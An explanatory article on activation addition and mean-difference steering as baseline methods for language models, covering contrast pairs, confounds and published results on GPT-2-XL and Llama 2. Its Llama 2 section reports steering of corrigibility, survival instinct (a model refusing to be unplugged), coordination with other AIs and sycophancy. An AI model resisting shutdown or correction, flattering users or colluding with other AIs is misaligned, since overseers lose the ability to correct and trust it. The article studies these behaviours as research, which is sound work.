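# Principal component analysis and activation addition as baseline methods for steering language models

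## What a steering vector is and why simple arithmetic might find one

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations while the model writes, in order to change what it writes. The model's weights and the user's prompt stay the same. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used steering vectors in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* to turn negative film reviews positive and to make a model talk about weddings whatever the prompt was. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used them in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* to raise or lower how often models that reason at length before answering abandon a line of reasoning.

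The hard part is finding the vector. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent, which adjusted a vector's numbers little by little until the small model GPT-2 reproduced a chosen sentence. This gave them one steering vector per sentence. They then flipped the sentiment of a sentence with simple arithmetic on these vectors. They averaged the vectors of 100 negative Yelp reviews and subtracted the average for 100 positive ones. When they doubled the difference and added it to the vector for "the taste is excellent!", GPT-2 wrote "the taste is unpleasant."

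Activation addition and principal component analysis compute a steering vector with simple arithmetic instead of searching for one. They use activations that the model produces whenever it reads a text, so they require among the least computation of any steering methods. Researchers usually compare new methods with these two.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses a token's vector and those of earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the token's vector. After the last layer, a final step converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.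 *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studies Llama 2-7B-Chat, a Meta chat model with 32 layers and vectors of 4096 entries.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one token. The residual stream is the running sum that the layers read from and add to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two of its properties that matter for steering. First, what a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. Second, no single entry of the list has a fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Finding a concept in the residual stream therefore means looking for a direction, which is a particular mixture of all 4096 entries.

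Steering uses the operation that the layers themselves use. A researcher picks a layer and replaces the activation *a* at that layer with

*a* + *λs*

where *s* is the steering vector and *λ*, the steering strength, is the number that multiplies it. The researcher also has to choose the tokens. Turner and colleagues add their vector near the beginning of the prompt, whereas Braun adds his at every step of the writing. The choice of layer makes a large difference. Subramani and colleagues scored how well a vector recovered its sentence on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. They reached 99 or more in the middle of GPT-2, at layer 6 or 7 of 12, but only 34 at the very first step and 7 just before the output. The strength needs tuning as well. In the example of the restaurant review, a strength of 1 changed nothing, and 1.5 gave "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter".

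### Concepts as directions

The usual explanation for why one fixed vector should have the same effect in a film review and in a recipe is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) expresses this as a sum. If features 1 and 2 are present in a text with intensities *x*₁ and *x*₂, the activation is *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂, where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the directions of the two features. If this holds, strengthening feature 1 adds more of *W*₁. All arithmetic steering relies on the consequence that subtracting the activation of a text without the feature from that of an otherwise equal text with it leaves a multiple of *W*₁.

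The idea is older than today's language models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) used word vectors, which represent each word as one list of numbers regardless of context. It reported that the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is closest to the vector for "Queen". The paper introduced a test of almost 20,000 such analogy questions, and the model that did best on questions of meaning answered 55% of them correctly. Random guessing would score close to zero, since every word in the vocabulary is a possible answer.

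The standard test of word-vector arithmetic overstated how well it worked, for some relations by a lot, because the search for the closest word left out the words of the question. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, put them back in, the closest word was the starting word itself in 93% of cases, such as "dog" in "banana is to bananas as dog is to what?" He also tried ignoring the subtraction and returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word. For plurals this gave the right answer 70% of the time, and moving in the *opposite* direction still gave it 45% of the time, because plurals are so close to their singulars that almost any small step finds them. Averaged over all categories, though, the arithmetic was right about 60% of the time, against 24% for the nearest neighbour alone. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus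 analogy test*, designed measures without this flaw and concluded that several popular sets of word vectors do encode regular relations.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that language models represent all features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some this way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. Some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, because its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data. A small model trained on the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were right only 62 to 75% of the time when telling black stones from white ones,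 but 99% of the time when telling the current player's stones from the opponent's.

The same survey distinguishes the claim that a feature is *readable* along a direction, meaning that a simple classifier can recover it from the activations, from the claim that the model uses that direction when it produces text. The first can be true without the second. Steering provides evidence about the second claim, which is why Turner and colleagues count their results as stronger evidence for the hypothesis than a classifier's accuracy. That inference is weaker if *s* contains something besides the intended concept, because the other content may be what changes the output.

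A steering vector probably contains more than the intended concept. A model seems to represent many more features than its activations have entries, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues (2022) call this superposition and showed it in small artificial networks. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a simple example in which three independent concepts lie in a plane. Their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so a push along one also moves another. Even a perfectly estimated direction may therefore have side effects, and researchers have only estimates from a limited number of texts.

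### A contrast pair and its confound

These texts usually come in contrast pairs, two texts meant to differ only in the concept that the vector should steer. In one of Braun's examples, the concept is a preference for quick rewards. A question offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The positive text is the question followed by "(B", and the negative text is the same question followed by "(A". The researcher runs the model on both texts, records the activation at the answer letter in each, and subtracts the negative text's activation from the positive text's. The subtraction removes most of what the two texts have in common.

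The difference should represent impatience, but the texts also differ in the letter. The letter is a confound, a feature other than the intended concept that differs between positive and negative examples. For simplicity, suppose the model represents impatience by a vector *p* and "the answer is B" by a vector *q*, equally long and at right angles. The difference is then *p* + *q*. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (same). It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine similarity between *p* + *q* and *p* is 1/√2, about 0.71, and it is the same between *p* + *q* and *q*, so the difference points towards the letter B as much as towards impatience.

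If the researcher tests this vector on new questions in which the impatient option is always B, both parts of the vector raise the score, and their effects can't be distinguished from the score alone. If the impatient option is A instead, the letter part counteracts the concept part and the score falls. Averaging over pairs in which the letters are swapped would cancel *q*, at least in this idealised case.

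Answer letters are an easy confound to spot. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, lists others that can't be seen by reading the texts: effects of a token's position, effects of the rescaling that models apply between layers, and differences of meaning unrelated to the concept. He uses prompts that begin "You are honest" and "You are dishonest" but otherwise match, and estimates that their activations are about 95% the same. The vector has to be extracted from the remaining 5%, which also contains the noise. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that superposition makes this worse, because factors that merely occur together in the examples can contaminate the estimate even when the concept is a direction.

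### The two baselines

Activation addition (ActAdd) steers a model with the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses the mean difference over many such pairs, which is the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Representation engineering (RepE), a set of methods from 2023, applies PCA to the activation differences of many contrast pairs and steers with the first direction it returns.

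Both methods serve as baselines because they need little computation. They use only forward passes, in which the model reads a text from the first layer to the last, as it does in ordinary use. Training also needs backward passes, which work out how each number in the model would have to change to reduce an error, and these take more memory and computing. Turner and colleagues report that their method runs on any machine that can run the model, and that they found most of their example pairs in minutes. There is little reason to use a method that requires training unless it performs better than these baselines. Researchers still use the simple arithmetic. The 2025 work by Venhoff and colleagues on reasoning models computes its vectors as a mean difference, using the average over the whole dataset in place of negative examples, because examples with backtracking do not come paired with matching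 examples without it.

Clark, whose own method does use training, argues that both baselines have a more basic problem than noise. Arithmetic finds directions that *separate* the two sets of examples, he says, but those directions don't necessarily *control* what the model writes. The survey by Lee and colleagues makes the same distinction between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses. Only an experiment can show whether this problem affects a given concept, and the experiment has to measure the concept itself rather than others that tend to occur with it.

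### Success by accident

An accidental success is a gain caused by a confound or by an unchecked property of the examples. The two cases need different remedies.

A confounded vector changes the score but changes the concept much less than the score suggests, or not at all. This would be true of *p* + *q* if the model responded only to *q*. On a test where B is always the impatient answer, the vector would seem to make the model impatient when it only made the letter B more likely. Linzen's plurals are an early example of a similar problem, since the right answers came largely from the neighbourhood of the starting word and not from the offset being tested. One can detect a confound by changing the test, either by swapping the letters or by letting the model write freely and checking whether it has become less patient.

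Lucky examples are harder to notice, because steering with them really does change how strongly the model expresses the concept. Suppose that 100 pairs about impatience all concern small sums of money, and that their activation differences point in nearly the same direction. Their mean is a clear vector, and adding it makes the model impatient in free text too. Another researcher writes 100 equally sensible pairs about money, food and careers, but the differences point in many directions and the mean steers poorly. The first researcher will report that arithmetic steering works for impatience, although it has only been shown to work with that set of pairs. Only a fresh set of examples would reveal this, because swapping letters doesn't test whether the result depends on the choice of pairs.

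Braun offers the closest evidence that such luck exists. He applied one recipe to 36 datasets of questions about a model's behaviour, and the vectors were more reliable on datasets where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity. This is a correlation across datasets on a single model, so the agreement may come from the concept rather than from how someone wrote the examples. Agreement also doesn't rule out the first kind of accident. If B is the positive answer in every pair, all the differences share the component *q*, and this confound produces part of their agreement.

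When a mean difference is used as a baseline, a confound that happens to raise its score can make it look as good as a trained method. An unlucky set of examples can make it look ineffective for a concept that it would have steered well with another set.

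## "Love" minus "Hate" in GPT-2-XL: steering with one pair of prompts

When Turner and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL the prompt "I hate you because", it continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." They then added the difference between its activations on "Love" and its activations on "Hate", and it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Computing this steering vector required no data beyond the two one-word prompts. GPT-2-XL is a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its activation vectors have 1,600 entries.

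### From two prompts to a vector

Activation addition has five steps:

1. The researcher writes a positive and a negative prompt, and pads the shorter one with spaces on the right until both have the same number of tokens.
2. The model reads each prompt, and the researcher records the activations that enter a chosen layer, one for each token.
3. The researcher subtracts the negative prompt's activations from the positive prompt's by position: first token minus first token, second minus second, and so on.
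4. The researcher multiplies the differences by the steering strength *λ*.
5. While the model reads the user's prompt, the researcher adds the result at the same layer, starting with the first token. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model writes its continuation.

Steering replaces the activation *a*ᵢ at position *i* of the user's prompt with *a*ᵢ + *λ*(*h*⁺ᵢ − *h*⁻ᵢ), where *h*⁺ᵢ and *h*⁻ᵢ are the activations of the two contrast prompts at the same position. The "steering vector" is therefore a short sequence of vectors, one for each token position in the contrast prompts, and it changes the activations at only that many positions in the user's prompt.

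Turner and colleagues chose the layer and the strength by trying combinations, usually layers 6 to 24 and strengths 3 to 20. The love vector worked best at layer 6, while a vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. They found that settings that suited one vector usually suited others at a similar level of abstraction, so they didn't have to repeat the search for every vector.

### How position enters the vector

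The subtraction matches tokens by position, not meaning. GPT-2 encodes "Love" as one token but "Hate" as two, "H" and "ate", so "Love" is padded with a space. The subtraction is then "Love" minus "H", followed by a space minus "ate". At the first position, the model has processed all of "Love" but only the "H" of "Hate", and it reaches the end of "Hate" at the second. "Anger" minus "Calm" similarly becomes "Ang" minus "Cal" and "er" minus "m".

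In longer prompts the mismatch can affect almost every token. One of the wedding vectors comes from the sentences "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", which line up as follows:

| Position | Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | zero |
| 1 | I | I | zero |
| 2 | talk | do | "talk" minus "do" |
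| 3 | about | not | "about" minus "not" |
| 4 | weddings | talk | "weddings" minus "talk" |
| 5 | constantly | about | "constantly" minus "about" |
| 6 | space | weddings | space minus "weddings" |
| 7 | space | constantly | space minus "constantly" |

The first two differences are zero because an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Two prompts have identical activations until their first differing token. The software puts the same marker at the start of every prompt, so the difference at position 0 is zero for every pair. A pair such as "Intent to praise" and "Intent to hurt" differs only at the end, where the subtraction compares "praise" with "hurt" in the same context.

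In the wedding pair, the words "do not" shift the rest of the negative sentence two positions to the right, so the vector adds the activation of "weddings" at position 4 and subtracts its activation at position 6. The vector can still be useful because each activation also carries information about the words before it, and the vector did get GPT-2-XL to talk about weddings. But this result alone doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the contrast between talking and not talking about weddings, and how much comes from "weddings" appearing earlier in one prompt.

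Turner and colleagues also found that spaces work well, both for padding the shorter prompt and as a neutral negative prompt, whereas the end-of-text token works notably poorly. They don't explain the difference. The end-of-text token may have a strong meaning of its own because it separates documents in the training data. Subtracting it would then remove more than what ordinary texts have in common.

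Position also determines which words of the user's prompt the vector affects. In "I hate you because", the second part of the love vector falls on the word "hate". Some of the change from insult to compliment could therefore come from weakening that word, and a prompt with "hate" in a later position would be a fairer test. In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues added the vector starting at the first token. They report that adding it later in the prompt steers more strongly, but that adding it at the last token reliably breaks the syntax of the continuation.

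### The wedding vector

The most thorough tests used a simpler wedding vector, the activations of " weddings" minus those of a space. The space before the word matters because GPT-2 has a single token for " weddings" but splits "Weddings" into three. Turner and colleagues added the vector at strength 1 to the prompt "I went up to my friend and said" and counted how many continuations contained one of nine words such as "bride", "marry" or "honeymoon". About 2% did without steering, compared with more than 90% when the vector was added at layer 6, the most effective layer. The vector already worked at the first layer, and its effect declined after layer 6.

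A model that wrote "wedding" after every other word would also pass this test, so they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual words of a text. On sentences about weddings, steering multiplied the model's perplexity by 0.875, meaning that it predicted them better. On unrelated sentences the ratio was 0.994, almost no change. These measurements exclude predictions at the positions where the vector was added, which are the ones it disturbs most.

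The vector also raised the probability of related words that were not in the prompt. Across 500 web documents, it made "bride" about five times as probable on average, and it raised "married", "dress" and "dating" as well. Two unrelated tokens, "OG" and "08", were among the ten that rose most, which Turner and colleagues suspect is due to superposition. On almost 30,000 general-knowledge sentences, the vector barely changed how often the right answer was among the model's top predictions.

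Steering had much less effect on other topics. For single-word vectors at strength 2, GPT-3.5 judged whether each continuation of "Did you know that" was about the intended topic. Steering raised the share that were by 5 to 20 percentage points, except for "art", which showed no such gain. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the wedding test, because the prompt and the measure differ. The wedding test also had a favourable prompt, which Turner and colleagues picked because they thought it gave the model an opportunity to bring up weddings.

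Turner and colleagues also tried adding only part of the wedding vector, for example the first 160 of its 1,600 entries, and increased the share step by step. For most prompts, the number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly. For the original prompt, however, the first 1,120 entries produced more wedding words than all 1,600. This is hard to explain if no single entry has a special meaning, because leaving out 30% of them should then mostly weaken the vector. Turner and colleagues take the result as a sign that the wedding feature is partly tied to particular entries, though they say this explanation is undemonstrated.

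### Is it just another word in the prompt?

Turner and colleagues tested whether adding the activations of "weddings" is equivalent to writing "weddings" at the start of the prompt. The extra word improved predictions on wedding sentences nearly as much as the vector did, with a ratio of 0.890, but it made predictions on unrelated sentences clearly worse, with a ratio of 1.132. So the two interventions aren't equivalent. The test doesn't show that steering is better than prompting, because someone who wanted text about weddings would write a proper instruction rather than a single word.

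In a second experiment, the researchers tested which part of the vector causes the steering effect. At layer 20, they added only the difference between the lookup-table entries for "Anger" and "Calm", leaving out everything the layers had computed. The continuations of "I think you're" showed little or no extra anger, whereas the normal vector made them abusive. Activations from layer 2, added at layer 20, had an intermediate effect, with some continuations being insults and others compliments.

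This comparison is complicated by the fact that activations are much smaller in magnitude in the earliest layers than at layer 20, so a vector taken from an early layer has a weaker effect even if it points in the right direction. When the researchers scaled the layer-2 vector up by a factor of about 2.9 to match the normal vector's magnitude, it steered better, but still not as well as the normal vector. This supports their view that the layers in between compute something useful for steering. It also explains why activation addition can do more than the word-vector arithmetic it grew out of.

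### A push ten times as long as the activation

The anger vector worked at strength 10. At strength 1 it is about as long as the activations it is added to, so at strength 10 it is nearly ten times as long. If the original activation *a* and the vector *s* have equal length and are at right angles, the sum *a* + 10*s* has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with *s* and only 0.10 with *a*. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so very little of *a* remains in the rescaled input. Turner and colleagues estimate that the vector makes up about 90% of the result.

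Surprisingly, the model still writes readable English after this, probably because the vector covers only two tokens after the start marker. In "I think you're", it practically overwrites "I" and "think" but is not added to the end of the prompt, where the model begins to write. The later tokens still draw on the changed ones, which is how the anger reaches the continuation. Braun instead adds a vector at every step of the writing, so a strength that suits one method is little guide to what suits the other.

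Strengths aren't comparable between vectors either. "Anger" minus "Calm" left the text readable even at strength 2,000, presumably because the rescaling cancels most of the extra length. The vector from the two long wedding sentences produced broken text at strength 100, and Turner and colleagues could not say why.

The push is so large that any vector of that length might change the model's tone, so the researchers tested random vectors as long as the anger vector. At strength 1, these had no visible effect on the text. At strength 10, the output changed noticeably but stayed about as coherent as before and didn't turn angry. Over dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the model's predictions more than the anger vector did, which suggests that the anger vector affects fewer things.

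This control shows that the vector's length alone doesn't cause the anger. It doesn't show whether the anger comes from the concept or from accidental differences between the two prompts, because a random vector contains neither. A vector from two other words with the same token lengths and capital letters would be a stricter comparison. The closest test they ran used a vector from random keystrokes, which impaired the model's English at a strength of 1,000.

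### Toxicity and sentiment

The researchers also tested the love vector on two benchmarks whose texts they had not written. In the first, a model continued passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that tends to provoke offensive continuations, and an automatic service scored the toxicity. In the second, a model continued film reviews, and a classifier checked whether the sentiment had reversed. The vector changes only the opening tokens of each text, so these tests don't depend on it being applied to a word like "hate".

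The version of the paper that tests OPT, an older Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, reports state-of-the-art (SOTA) results on toxicity and on turning negative reviews positive. Gavin Leech, one of the co-authors, has posted a version prepared for the ICLR 2025 conference under the original title, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). It states that the method "does not achieve SOTA". This version lists OPT among the models of "earlier versions", so it is the more recent of the two.

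| Test | Unsteered | Activation addition | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, OPT: toxicity (lower is better) | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.122 |
| Earlier version, OPT: negative review turned positive | 0.445 | 0.564 | 0.624 |
| Earlier version, OPT: positive review turned negative | 0.175 | 0.432 | 0.631 |
| Later version, Llama 3: toxicity | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| Later version, Llama 3: toxicity on /pol/ posts | 0.323 | 0.305 | 0.205 |
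| Later version: negative review turned positive | 0.200 | 0.349 | 0.459 |
| Later version: positive review turned negative | 0.207 | 0.395 | 0.471 |

The love vector moved every score in the intended direction in both versions, so a single pair of words steers sentiment even on texts that nobody chose for the purpose. But how it compares with other methods changed between the versions.

The earlier claim about sentiment depended on the choice of model. Activation addition scored 0.669 on negative reviews with Llama 3, while the best competitor, PREADD, which uses a contrasting prompt to alter a model's predictions, scored 0.624. But PREADD's score came from OPT, and activation addition scored only 0.564 on that model.

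Fluency is an even clearer case. In the earlier toxicity test, activation addition had a disfluency score (the perplexity of the generated text under another model) of 13.8, and the two variants of PREADD had 51.7 and 56.6. The competitors' figures came from earlier publications, in which the model could pick any token. Turner and colleagues had allowed only the most probable tokens, which together made up 30% of the probability, and this makes any text more predictable. The published PREADD scores also came from a different scoring model. The order reversed in the later version, which standardised the tests: PREADD scored 16.7 and activation addition 20.4. Much of the earlier advantage probably came from the differences in sampling and scoring, not from the vector.

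Steering also made the text less fluent in the later tests. On posts from /pol/, a notoriously abusive message board, Turner and colleagues lowered toxicity by only 6%, while disfluency rose from 19.3 to 48.0. In the review tests, disfluency rose from about 18 to 29. Hao (2025) likewise found in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* that steering with contrasting examples increases perplexity overall, though larger models degrade less.

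### What didn't work

Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" failed both at layer 10 with strength 3, where the model continued "I hate you because" with "you're a jerk," and at layer 6 with strength 10. Turner and colleagues conclude that the negative prompt helps to specify the direction. Their conclusion fits the reasoning behind contrast pairs, but they support it with only a few sample texts and no counts.

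Conditional instructions also failed. For one vector, the positive prompt stated a rule that the speaker screams "AAAAHHHH" after every mention of "goose", and the negative prompt was "I can say goose". With this vector at strength 7, a text about the geese in New York's parks turned into fragments about dying and raised hands. A prompt's content can evidently enter the text through its activations, but the model did not follow the rule. About an hour of searching also failed to find a vector that would make the model write French.

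Some of the published successes are ambiguous. One steering vector is the activations for "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" minus those for "I talk about people getting hurt". It was tested on a story in which a rock flies towards a child. Without steering, GPT-2-XL wrote that the rock hit the child in the head. With steering, it wrote that the rock "was never talked about." This removed the injury, as intended, but the model mostly repeated the wording of the "NEVER" prompt. Scoring the output only on whether it contains an injury would count this as a success.

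Turner and colleagues then repeated five demonstrations on Llama-13B, a larger model from Meta. The love and praise vectors worked again, and three others didn't:

- With the anger vector, "I think you're" continued with "a very lucky person".
- A vector meant to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome left it in Paris.
- The vector against talk of injuries did not save the child from the rock.

All five used the layer and strength that had worked on GPT-2-XL. Layer 20 of one model may not correspond to layer 20 of another, so some of them might have worked after a new search. Poor alignment of the prompts doesn't explain the pattern, because the two Eiffel Tower sentences differ only in their last word. The wedding vector did work on a third model, GPT-J-6B, where it again mainly raised the probability of wedding-related tokens.

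### How the examples were selected

The researchers reported that they chose their demonstrations by trying contrast pairs until they found ones that worked, generating three continuations for each, and printing the one they found most compelling. They thought twelve vectors showed something distinctive, but left one out because its three continuations were unimpressive. For the love example at the start of this section, they chose from thirty continuations because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without profanity.

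Picking the best of three makes a weak effect look reliable. If a vector produces the desired tone in one continuation out of three, the chance that at least one of three shows it is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. With thirty attempts, at least one success is practically certain. Turner and colleagues did take some precautions. They fixed the sampling settings before the experiments began and asked an outside researcher to choose settings without knowing theirs. The demonstrations also worked with the outside researcher's settings.

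Whether the result is a fluke depends more on how the pairs were selected than on how the continuations were. More samples from the same vector would show how often it works, but not how many equally sensible pairs would have failed. The researchers don't report how many pairs they discarded, but their results suggest that small changes to the prompts can decide whether steering works. "Anger" minus "Calm" produced furious text, while " anger" minus "calm", in lower case and with a space before the first word only, had little effect at the same strength. The two vectors had comparable lengths, so a difference in length doesn't explain the failure. Several slight variations of the Eiffel Tower sentences also worked much less well than the published pair, and nobody identified why.

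The published anger pair was a lucky example. It does produce angry text, but its success depends on a capital letter or a missing space, which no one would have predicted from the meaning of the words. A researcher who had started with the lower-case pair might have concluded that activation addition can't produce angry text. The result of using activation addition as a baseline therefore depends on who writes the two prompts. Averaging over many pairs at least gives the quirks of each pair a chance to cancel.

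## Hundreds of answer pairs in Llama 2: steering with the mean difference

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) replaces the single pair of prompts with several hundred. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) steered the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, using between 290 and 1,000 contrast pairs for each of seven behaviours. The 2024 conference version lists the first author as Rimsky, so later work cites the method under both names.

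### One letter at the end of a question

Each contrast pair is a two-option question that ends in one answer letter or the other, like Braun's question about impatience. One of the pairs for corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected or changed by humans, asks the model whether it accepts a new core goal. Option A accepts and option B objects, so the text that ends in "(A" is the positive one. The method then has four steps:

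1. The model reads both texts, and the researcher records the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer.
2. The researcher subtracts the negative activation from the positive one and averages the differences over all pairs.
3. The researcher rescales the vectors for the different behaviours to the same length, so that a strength of 1 is comparable between them.
4. While the model answers a new question, the researcher adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

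For *n* questions *x*ᵢ, the mean difference is

*s* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*a*(*x*ᵢ, positive letter) − *a*(*x*ᵢ, negative letter)]

where *a* stands for the activation at the letter. Both texts have the same number of tokens and differ only in the last one, so the misaligned words that complicated activation addition can't arise. Computing a vector took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

The letter is a good place to read the activation because the text before it doesn't reveal which answer the model will give. Panickssery and colleagues had the model continue writing after the letter to see what would follow. In one question, a Sikh user asks which of two views the assistant shares. After the letter for the user's own view, Llama 2 wrote "As a Sikh, I completely agree", and after the other letter it defended the existence of other spiritual paths. The activation at the letter therefore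 probably contains information about the upcoming justification as well as the letter itself.

The researchers tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the smaller model and at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. They compared layers on the same held-out questions they used to measure the effects, which slightly favours the chosen layer. The bias is probably small, since neighbouring layers gave similar results and the same layers suited all seven behaviours.

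### Seven behaviours, two kinds of test

The multiple-choice test used 50 new questions per behaviour and measured the average probability of the letter that matches the behaviour. In the free-text test, the model answered 50 questions without seeing answer options, and GPT-4 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 10. These are the results for the 7-billion model at layer 13, with the vector subtracted (−1), left out (0) or added (+1):

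| Behaviour | Pairs | Letter probability: −1 | 0 | +1 | Free-text score: −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward (impatience) | 950 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
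| Survival instinct | 903 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Subtracting the vector lowered the letter probability for all seven behaviours, both in this model and in the 13-billion-parameter one. Adding it was less reliable. It raised the probability for five behaviours here and six in the larger model, but made the sycophantic letter slightly less likely in both. Panickssery and colleagues nevertheless write that CAA consistently steers all the behaviours they tested. These results are also averages, and Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steering has the opposite of the intended effect on some individual questions.

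The two tests disagree on three behaviours, so a multiple-choice score is evidently a poor substitute for reading what the model writes. Adding the vectors for impatience and sycophancy did not raise the probability of the matching letters, but it clearly raised the free-text scores. Adding the refusal vector raised the letter probability from 0.42 to 0.89 but did not change the free-text score. At twice the strength, the refusal vector did change at least one answer. Asked about its favourite planet, the model said it has no personal preferences when the vector was added, and called itself a space enthusiast when the vector was subtracted.

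The name of a vector can also mislead. The "survival instinct" vector represents the *absence* of a survival instinct. The model agreed to be unplugged when the researchers added the vector and refused when they subtracted it. They also instructed GPT-4 to award 10 points for being comfortable with shutdown. Alex Turner, a co-author of both CAA and activation addition, warned in the blog post *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (2024) that calling something a corrigibility vector doesn't mean it produces the kind of corrigibility its makers had in mind.

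### Side effects

Panickssery and colleagues measured side effects with MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. They took ten questions per subject and reduced each to two options. Without steering, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. When they added or subtracted each of the seven vectors, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, and they concluded that steering does not significantly affect performance. But guessing between two options gives 0.50, so the unsteered model was only 0.13 above chance. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average to 0.57, which removed almost half of that margin.

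They also tested the sycophancy vector on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On the 13-billion-parameter model, subtracting the vector raised the average probability of the true answer from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the probability to 0.57. Larger strengths made the text worse, so they used only a small range.

A knowledge test would not reveal whether a vector for one behaviour also changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes with mean-difference vectors in three newer models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Another model scored the steered texts from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly affected another in 33 to 50% of the pairs tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared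 with about 0.007 points for random directions. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the 67 vectors still reliably changed the behaviour they targeted.

A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounts for about 64% of the variation in these side effects, but roughly half of the significant effects stay largely the same when Ong and colleagues remove it. Answer length alone explains at most 19% of the effects. The measurements don't show where this trade-off comes from. The behaviours may be connected inside the models, or the positive examples for many of them may have been more elaborate than the negative ones. Averaging over more pairs would not help in the second case.

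### What averaging removes

Suppose that the activation difference of pair *i* is a sum of three parts:

*d*ᵢ = *c* + *b* + *r*ᵢ

The vector *c* is the intended concept. The vector *b* is a systematic confound, which is the same in every pair. The vector *r*ᵢ is random variation, which differs from pair to pair and has an average of zero. The mean difference over *n* pairs is then

*s* = *c* + *b* + (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ)/*n*

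Averaging over *n* pairs leaves *c* and *b* unchanged, because they are the same in every pair, while the random parts partly cancel. If the random parts are independent and have a typical length of *σ*, the squared length of their sum is about *nσ*². Dividing the sum by *n* reduces its squared length to about *σ*²/*n*. The random part of the steering vector then has a typical length of *σ*/√*n*, so using a hundred times as many pairs makes it ten times shorter.

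For example, suppose the concept contributes 1 to every difference. The positive text is always longer, which contributes 2 along a "text length" direction, and the pairs differ in topic, which contributes +3 or −3 at random. If the three directions are at right angles, the cosine similarity between a single difference and the concept direction is 1/√(1² + 2² + 3²), or 0.27. Averaging 100 pairs shrinks the topic contribution to about 3/√100 = 0.3 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the similarity rises to 1/√(1² + 2² + 0.3²), or 0.44.

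| Pairs | Typical topic part left | Similarity to the concept | Same, if both texts are equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.45 | above 0.99 |

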